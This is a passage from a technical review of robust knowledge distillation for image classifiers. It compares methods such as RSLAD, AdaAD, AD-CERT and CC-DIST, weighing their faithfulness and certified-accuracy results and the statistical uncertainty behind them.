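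| Student, both with α = 0.5 | Difference found by attack | Verified upper bound | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 0.226 | 0.497 | 0.271 |
| FD | 0.199 | 0.525 | 0.326 |

The attack now finds smaller differences for FD, but the proven upper limit is lower for RSLAD. Each student's true average lies between the values in the two columns, and RSLAD's range lies entirely inside FD's, so the results do not prove which student is more faithful.

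FD's design may explain this pattern. An FD student's confidences follow the teacher's across the ball, so they cover a wider range, which loosens the verified bound. An RSLAD student's confidences vary less, which makes them easier to bound but leaves them further from the teacher's wherever the teacher's change. FD had the lower result under attack even though the ablation put it at a disadvantage, because at α = 0.5 FD's loss includes the true label and RSLAD's does not.

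Lamb and colleagues proved that the FD student is more faithful than the RSLAD student on one CIFAR-10 image, but their proof cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of α.

### What a sample of 100 images can show

The CIFAR-10 percentages are whole numbers, so they probably come from a sample of about 100 test images. The teacher's clean accuracy is 72.0% in the results table but 63.09% in the text, which also suggests a small subset.

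If the sample was 100 random images, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of 4.5 points and a 95% interval of about 63% to 81%. The 63.09% given in the text is at the very edge of that interval. A teacher with that true accuracy would score 72% or more on about one random sample in 25, so the two figures are compatible if the subset happened to be unusually easy for the teacher. The subset may also not have been random, or the two figures may describe different networks.

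Differences between students are hard to judge on so few images. At 4/255, the RSLAD student agreed with its teacher on 76% of images and the ARD student on 67%. If these figures came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 6.4 points, and a nine-point gap would be unremarkable. But the students saw the same images, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many images only one student agreed with its teacher on, which the published percentages don't show. If there were nine such images, all favoring RSLAD, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only once in 256 times. If there were 31, split 20 to 11 in RSLAD's favor, chance would do so about once in seven times.

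The ablation's gaps, 0.027 for the attack and 0.028 for the verified bound, are similarly uncertain. If the bounds also come from 100 images and vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.15, each average has a standard error of 0.015, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of 0.021. Using the same images for both students probably reduces the error of the difference, but the reduction can't be calculated from the published averages. These standard errors also leave out the variation between training runs, which would remain even with all 10,000 test images.

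### Evidence from larger networks

AdaAD offers a partial check, because at α = 1 it is nearly the same method as FD and Huang and colleagues tested it on networks of ordinary size. They also used α = 1 for ARD and RSLAD, which removes the unequal setting in the CIFAR-10 comparison. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in percent:

| Dataset | Teacher | Student | RSLAD | AdaAD |
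|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-20 (86.03 / 57.71) | ResNet18 | 83.52 / 48.66 | 85.58 / 51.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-20 (86.03 / 57.71) | MobileNetV2 | 81.11 / 46.75 | 83.79 / 47.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 (87.20 / 51.79) | ResNet18 | 83.60 / 48.45 | 86.75 / 50.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 (87.20 / 51.79) | MobileNetV2 | 83.24 / 47.18 | 86.80 / 47.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10 (64.07 / 30.57) | ResNet18 | 59.55 / 27.77 | 62.19 / 26.74 |
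| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10 (64.07 / 30.57) | MobileNetV2 | 56.04 / 24.56 | 61.44 / 25.91 |

AdaAD's student is closer to its teacher in clean accuracy in all six rows, and closer under AutoAttack in five. This has some bearing on faithfulness, because the gap between two networks' accuracies is the smallest share of images on which their answers can differ. In the third row, RSLAD's student must differ from the teacher on at least 3.6% of clean test images and AdaAD's on at least 0.45%. The actual shares could be higher, because two networks with identical accuracy can still be wrong about different images. Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the networks are.

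Huang and colleagues may have underestimated RSLAD. They trained it for 200 epochs without its clean-image term, whereas the RSLAD paper used 300 epochs and both loss terms. The RSLAD paper reports 51.49% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet18 distilled from a teacher less robust than the WideResNet-34-20 in the table. That is slightly above AdaAD's best score there.

AdaAD had a smaller lead or none in independent reruns. Huang and colleagues found an advantage of 2.7 points under AutoAttack with a WideResNet-34-20 teacher and a ResNet18 student. Lee and Chung found 1.9 points with a ResNet18 student and what appears to be the same teacher. In Li and colleagues' reruns, RSLAD was usually ahead of AdaAD.

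A target that changes with the perturbed image helps when training uses larger perturbations. Huang and colleagues raised the radius of the training attack from 8/255 to 32/255 and kept the test radius at 8/255. Every method with a fixed target fell below 60% accuracy on clean images and below 40% under AutoAttack, since a large enough perturbation can make the clean-image answer wrong. AdaAD, whose target changes with the image, kept nearly the same clean accuracy, and its AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.06% to 52.86% with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher.

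The last figure is a point higher than the teacher's 51.79%, so the student withstood AutoAttack on some images where the teacher did not. The two probably gave different answers somewhere in the perturbation balls around those images, even though the loss rewards only agreement.

Attacking through the teacher is the most compute-intensive part of the method. An ablation in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) removed the teacher from AdaAD's attack on CIFAR-100, and the student's robustness fell significantly. Adding the paper's own gradient-matching term more than made up for the drop and took less training time. A version of FD that needs less compute might therefore be possible, though the ablation measured robustness and not faithfulness.

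The RSLAD paper has a related result about using the same quantity in the attack and the loss, as FD does. A ResNet18 trained with ARD for 300 epochs scored 49.70% under AutoAttack. Replacing only the attack with RSLAD's gave 50.35%, replacing only the loss gave 49.94%, and replacing both gave 51.49%. The two changes together gained 1.8 points, twice the sum of their separate gains, but the differences are small enough that noise could explain part of this.

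### Replications

No one seems to have published a replication of the faithfulness measurements. Lamb and colleagues posted their paper in June 2023 and revised it that August, and Lamb's page still lists it as a preprint. Later work on AdaAD measures accuracy under attack rather than faithfulness. Teuber and colleagues verify pairs of networks but do not compare distillation methods.

The empirical half would be simple to repeat at a realistic size. Huang and colleagues have released their code, so anyone could train AdaAD and RSLAD students at several values of α and search all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for the largest confidence differences. The verified half would be much harder to repeat at that size, because the bounds are already too loose to determine the predicted class on Lamb and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 networks.

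## Can distillation help train a student whose own robustness is certified?

Proving that a student stays close to its teacher is hard even for small networks. It is easier to prove that the student's predicted class stays correct throughout a ball around an input, because the verifier has to bound only one network. Distillation from a robust teacher can help produce students for which such proofs succeed, but it usually raises certified accuracy by only about one percentage point or less over similar training without a teacher.

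### Why a robust network can be hard to certify

The worst-case loss on an image is the highest cross-entropy that the network reaches anywhere in the ball. Computing it exactly is too slow for training, but two approximations enclose it:

loss on an attacked image ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from interval bounds

Adversarial training lowers only the left-hand side, so a verifier's bounds can stay very loose. Suppose two values inside a network each vary by up to 0.1 in either direction within the ball, and the next neuron computes 10 times the first minus 10 times the second. If the two values always rise and fall together, the neuron's output never changes, and no attack can exploit it. Interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent, so it bounds the output's variation at 10 · 0.1 + 10 · 0.1 = 2 in either direction. With weights of 1 and −1, that bound would be only 0.2.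 Adversarial training does not penalise large weights that cancel in this way.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports large gaps between empirical and certified robustness. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, an adversarially trained network had 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a verifier given 600 seconds per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At 8/255, the figures were 41.62% and zero. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, they were 34.17% and 17.4%, so certification can partly succeed when the radius is small.

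Some of these failures may hide real weaknesses. Gowal and colleagues attacked an image of an 8 within a ball of radius 0.1, using 200 steps of PGD from 10 starting points, and the network still classified it correctly. An exhaustive search of the same ball found a version that the network classified as a 2.

### Training on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses interval arithmetic during training so that the network learns weights that give tight bounds. For each image, it works as follows.

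1. Give every pixel a range from ε below its value to ε above it.
2. At each linear layer, apply the layer to the midpoints of the ranges, and apply the absolute values of its weights to their half-widths.
3. At each ReLU, apply the function to both ends of the range.
4. At the output, take the lower bound of the true class's logit and the upper bound of every other logit. These are the worst-case logits.
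5. Compute the cross-entropy of the worst-case logits with the true label, and update the weights to reduce it.

Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the logit | [2, 4] | [0, 1.5] | [−1, 1] | – |
| Logits on the attacked image | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Worst-case logits | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.68 |

The worst-case loss is between 0.12 and 0.68. Class 1 has the highest value even in the worst-case logits, so the intervals alone prove that the prediction is correct throughout the ball.

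Calculating the interval bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Gowal and colleagues found training unstable without a gradual start, so they raised the radius slowly from zero. They also began with the clean-image loss and shifted weight to the interval loss until the two losses had equal weight. The best certified accuracy for a single network rose from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

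Training on tighter bounds, such as linear relaxations, usually gives worse results. The explanation Melis and colleagues cite from earlier research is that tighter bounds make the loss function less continuous and harder to optimise.

IBP lowers clean accuracy considerably. It penalises every weight that widens an interval, including weights that would help the network on clean images. Newer methods therefore combine the interval loss with adversarial training. The simplest, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average:

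(1 − λ) · CE(student(x′), y) + λ · CE(worst-case logits, y)

x′ is the attacked image, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the interval loss. (The papers call this weight α, but earlier sections of this report use α for the weight of the soft labels.) A related method, CC-IBP, averages the true class's leads over the other classes before computing a single cross-entropy. With λ = 0.5, the example above gives a loss of 0.40 for MTL-IBP and 0.31 for CC-IBP. A third method, SABR, computes intervals only for a small box around the attacked image.

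Researchers call such a loss expressive if it moves continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss as λ increases. A loss between the two may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it can't be used to prove that the network is robust. This is acceptable because a verifier checks the network after training.

The comparison by Melis and colleagues shows the trade-off on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent:

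| Training | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.67 / about 0 | 73.55 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 |

Each zero was measured on only ten images. At the smaller radius, MTL-IBP improves greatly on IBP in both columns. At the larger radius, it gains about six points of clean accuracy but almost no certified accuracy.

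### AD-CERT

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced in June 2026, changes one part of MTL-IBP. The student still trains on attacked images, but the teacher's confidences replace the true label there:

(1 − λ) · KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x′)) + λ · CE(worst-case logits, y)

The first term is ARD's distillation term at temperature 1, which amounts to adversarial training with soft labels. The second is the ordinary interval loss, computed for the student alone. In each training step, PGD attacks the student, the fixed teacher processes the clean image, and interval arithmetic bounds the student's logits. The teacher's forward pass is the only computation added to MTL-IBP.

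Melis and colleagues leave the teacher out of the interval term because the teacher is accurate on clean inputs and resists attacks but has no tight bounds to transfer. They also argue that soft labels make the first term smoother because, as in ARD, they give the student a finite target, whereas the loss on the true label keeps falling as the student's margin for the correct class grows. The interval term still uses the true label, so this benefit applies only to the first term.

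The distillation term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT falls outside the formal definition of an expressive loss. Its certificates remain valid because they come from the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. Branch and bound splits a problem into cases until the bounds are tight enough to decide each one. Melis and colleagues first ran AutoAttack on every correctly classified image, then tried progressively stronger verification methods on the images it failed to break, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

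The next table gives their results in percent. The last column shows the best certified accuracy they list for any earlier method using ordinary ReLU networks.

| Dataset | Radius | Teacher, clean / AutoAttack | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified | Best earlier method, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47 / 98.97 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 | 98.52 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43 / 93.83 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 | 93.95 |
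| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67 / 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 64.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55 / 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 35.52 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78 / 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 | 27.88 |

On MNIST, the leads over earlier methods are negligible, at one image and three images out of 10,000. On the other datasets, they are 0.31 to 0.48 points. SortNet does better than all the ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a certified accuracy of 40.39%. Its architecture is 1-Lipschitz, meaning its output cannot change by more than its input does.

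Melis and colleagues repeated training three times, but only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy with a spread of 0.15 points, and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% with a spread of 0.90. The two losses differ only in the label on the attacked image, so the 0.73-point gap is a reasonable estimate of what the teacher adds, but it is smaller than the spread of the MTL-IBP runs.

Much of that gain may not depend on the teacher's robustness. In a separate ablation at the same radius, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 35.85% with its robust teacher and 35.37% with an ordinary one. CC-IBP, which has no teacher, reached 34.80%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training on soft labels.

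In another ablation, the teacher received the attacked image instead of the clean one, as in AdaAD and faithful distillation. Certified accuracy fell to 35.03% and clean accuracy to 51.79%. This is probably because the student has to follow changes in the teacher's confidences across the ball, while certification is easiest when the student's output barely changes. If so, training a student to be faithful can conflict with training it to be certifiable.

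Making a student certifiable also lowers its clean accuracy far more at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a student that Melis and colleagues trained without the interval term had 88.64% clean accuracy and 73.62% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 79.21% and 68.39% with the term. At 8/255, with the same teacher for both students, the term lowered clean accuracy from 77.08% to 53.49% and AutoAttack accuracy from 41.64% to 36.46%.

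The weight λ controls this trade-off. On TinyImageNet, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.0005 steadily raised clean and AutoAttack accuracy. Certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply once the interval loss had too little influence to keep the bounds tight.

### CC-DIST and the place of the teacher in the loss

CC-DIST, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, matches features (the values that enter the network's last layer) instead of confidences. It extends CC-IBP with a distillation term that includes interval bounds on the student's features.

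For each feature, the method mixes the student's value on the attacked image with the lower and upper interval bounds, using the same λ as CC-IBP. The loss is the squared distance from the teacher's clean-image value to the farther end of the resulting range. Suppose the teacher's value is 1.0, the student's value on the attacked image is 0.8, and its interval is [0.2, 1.6]. With λ = 0.5, the mixed range is [0.5, 1.2]. The lower end is farther from the teacher's value, at a distance of 0.5, so the loss is 0.25. If λ were zero, the loss would be 0.04. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the student's features towards the teacher's and narrows their intervals.

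The paper compares CC-DIST with CC-IBP over six training runs each. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent:

| Dataset | Radius | CC-IBP | CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 26.41 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 14.12 |

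This comparison is the strongest evidence that a teacher helps certified training, because both methods share the same code and the runs show how much results vary. Only the gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 is within the noise. All the scores may be slightly too high because the settings were chosen on the evaluation images, a common practice in this field. Using an ordinary teacher lowered certified accuracy at 2/255 by about two points, from 64.60% to 62.52%.

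Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST in their own setup, with the same teacher and verifier as AD-CERT. They report that AD-CERT's certified accuracy was up to 5.40 points higher:

| Dataset | Radius | Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.38 | 65.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CC-DIST | 81.04 | 69.97 | 59.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49 | 36.46 | 35.60 |
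| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CC-DIST | 54.32 | 35.69 | 34.55 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38 | 30.68 | 27.68 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CC-DIST | 43.79 | 32.66 | 23.57 |

AD-CERT's advantage is probably smaller than 5.40 points. CC-DIST reached 64.43% at that radius in its own paper, only 0.65 points below AD-CERT's main result. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap, and they name the teacher as the main remaining difference between the setups. At 8/255, they found CC-DIST more sensitive than AD-CERT to the choice of teacher.

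The comparison also does not prove that AD-CERT's student is more robust. At 2/255, the true share of robustly classified images lies between 65.20% and 68.38% for AD-CERT and between 59.80% and 69.97% for CC-DIST. AD-CERT's student is easier to verify, but CC-DIST's may withstand attacks on more images.

It remains unclear whether confidences transfer better than features. The CC-DIST paper also tested a loss that matched logits, and its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 63.65%, about a point lower than with feature matching. That loss mixed interval bounds into the student's logits before comparing them with the teacher's, whereas AD-CERT keeps the bounds and the teacher apart. This separation might explain AD-CERT's better result, but it made little difference for features. A version of CC-DIST that matched features on clean images, with no intervals in the distillation term, reached 64.50%.

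In both papers' main experiments, the teacher and student are seven-layer convolutional networks of the same size, so the results show transfer from a network that is hard to verify to one that is easier to verify, not compression. The CC-DIST paper also tried a larger teacher, a ResNet18 variant, on TinyImageNet. This teacher was more accurate and more robust than the usual one, but its student had lower certified accuracy (26.09% instead of 27.40%). The larger teacher had trained for only 30 epochs, compared with 100 for the usual one, so a longer schedule might help.

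### Randomised smoothing

Interval training makes a network easier for a verifier to analyse. Randomised smoothing doesn't analyse the network's layers, so it works for networks of any size. It classifies many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most frequent class. The certificate applies to this procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the underlying network.

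If noisy copies receive the top class with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within a radius of:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. Raising p₁ to 0.99 and lowering p₂ to 0.01 increases it to 0.58. In practice, the probabilities are estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

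The radius measures Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes to all the colour values, so an attacker can change one value a lot or many values a little. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, a radius of 0.25 guarantees protection only up to about 1.15/255 per value. Certified accuracies from smoothing are therefore not comparable with those of AD-CERT.

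Training a network to do well under smoothing can be slow. In *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) found that three leading methods took 5 to 46 times as long as ordinary training. They proposed certified robustness transfer (CRT), which uses a slow method only once, to train the teacher. The student then trains on noisy images, without attacks or true labels, to minimize the Euclidean distance between its confidences and the teacher's on the same noisy image.

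Agreement with the teacher translates directly into a certificate here. Suppose the teacher gives the correct class to 90% of an image's noisy copies, and the student disagrees with it on at most 5% of them. The student is then correct on at least 85%, which guarantees a radius of 0.26 at σ = 0.25. The networks need to agree only on most random copies, whereas an interval or verifier certificate requires a correct answer at every point in the ball. (The bound that Vaishnavi and colleagues print in support of CRT is much weaker. It leaves out the teacher's own confidence, so a student that matches its teacher perfectly gets a guaranteed average confidence of only zero.)

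On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet110 teacher with SmoothMix, the fastest of the three methods, and distilled it into three newer architectures. The table compares these students with the same architectures trained directly with SmoothMix, at σ = 0.25. The average certified radius includes misclassified images, each with a radius of zero.

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | Average certified radius | Training time |
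|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt29 | SmoothMix | 75.98% | 53.78% | 0.516 | 45.2 hours |
| ResNeXt29 | CRT | 77.57% | 58.31% | 0.558 | 4.8 hours |
| DLA | SmoothMix | 77.72% | 57.69% | 0.551 | 35.6 hours |
| DLA | CRT | 77.31% | 58.26% | 0.554 | 3.5 hours |
| RegNetX | SmoothMix | 76.48% | 56.36% | 0.538 | 15.4 hours |
| RegNetX | CRT | 77.89% | 59.36% | 0.564 | 3.4 hours |

CRT trained students about eight times faster on average, with equal or better certified accuracy. Total training time for all three networks fell from 96.2 hours to 11.7. Training the teacher took another 19.0 hours, so someone without a teacher would still save about two thirds of the time.

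A small teacher can also train a larger student. Training a ResNet20 teacher and its ResNet110 student took 10.1 hours in total, compared with 19.0 for training the ResNet110 directly, and the student's average radius was 0.540 instead of 0.550. On ImageNet, the loss of robustness was much larger. A ResNet50 student with a ResNet18 teacher had an average radius of 0.661, compared with 0.799 for a ResNet50 trained with SmoothMix alone. The student's radius was close to its teacher's 0.653, so the weaker teacher seems to have limited the student.

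CRT fails when the teacher's certificates are of a different kind. Vaishnavi and colleagues tried a teacher trained with CROWN-IBP, which uses interval and linear bounds. The teacher's average certified radius under smoothing was only 0.064, and the student's was 0.065.

CC-DIST and AD-CERT, both from 2026, extend robust distillation to certificates with no chance of error. The CC-DIST paper also describes work that distils a non-robust measure of how similar two images look into a 1-Lipschitz student network. The student's robustness comes from its architecture, so the teacher does not have to be robust.

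### What the certificates cover

Each certificate applies to one test image, one radius and the class the student predicts. It does not cover other kinds of change, such as rotation, or images from a different source. A new image needs its own proof, and branch and bound is too slow to run each time a device classifies an image. Certifying AD-CERT's CIFAR-10 student at 2/255 took about three days.

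These certificates apply to real trained networks, whereas KDIGA's guarantee assumes a perfect student, but they don't limit how much the student can differ from its teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT's student is 19.86 percentage points less accurate than its teacher on clean images, so the two predict different classes on at least 19.86% of those images.

The student's certificates rarely prove even that the two networks agree throughout a ball, because that also requires a certificate for the teacher, and most of the teachers here have almost none. Interval training also leaves a verified bound on the confidence difference loose, because the range of the teacher's confidences stays wide.
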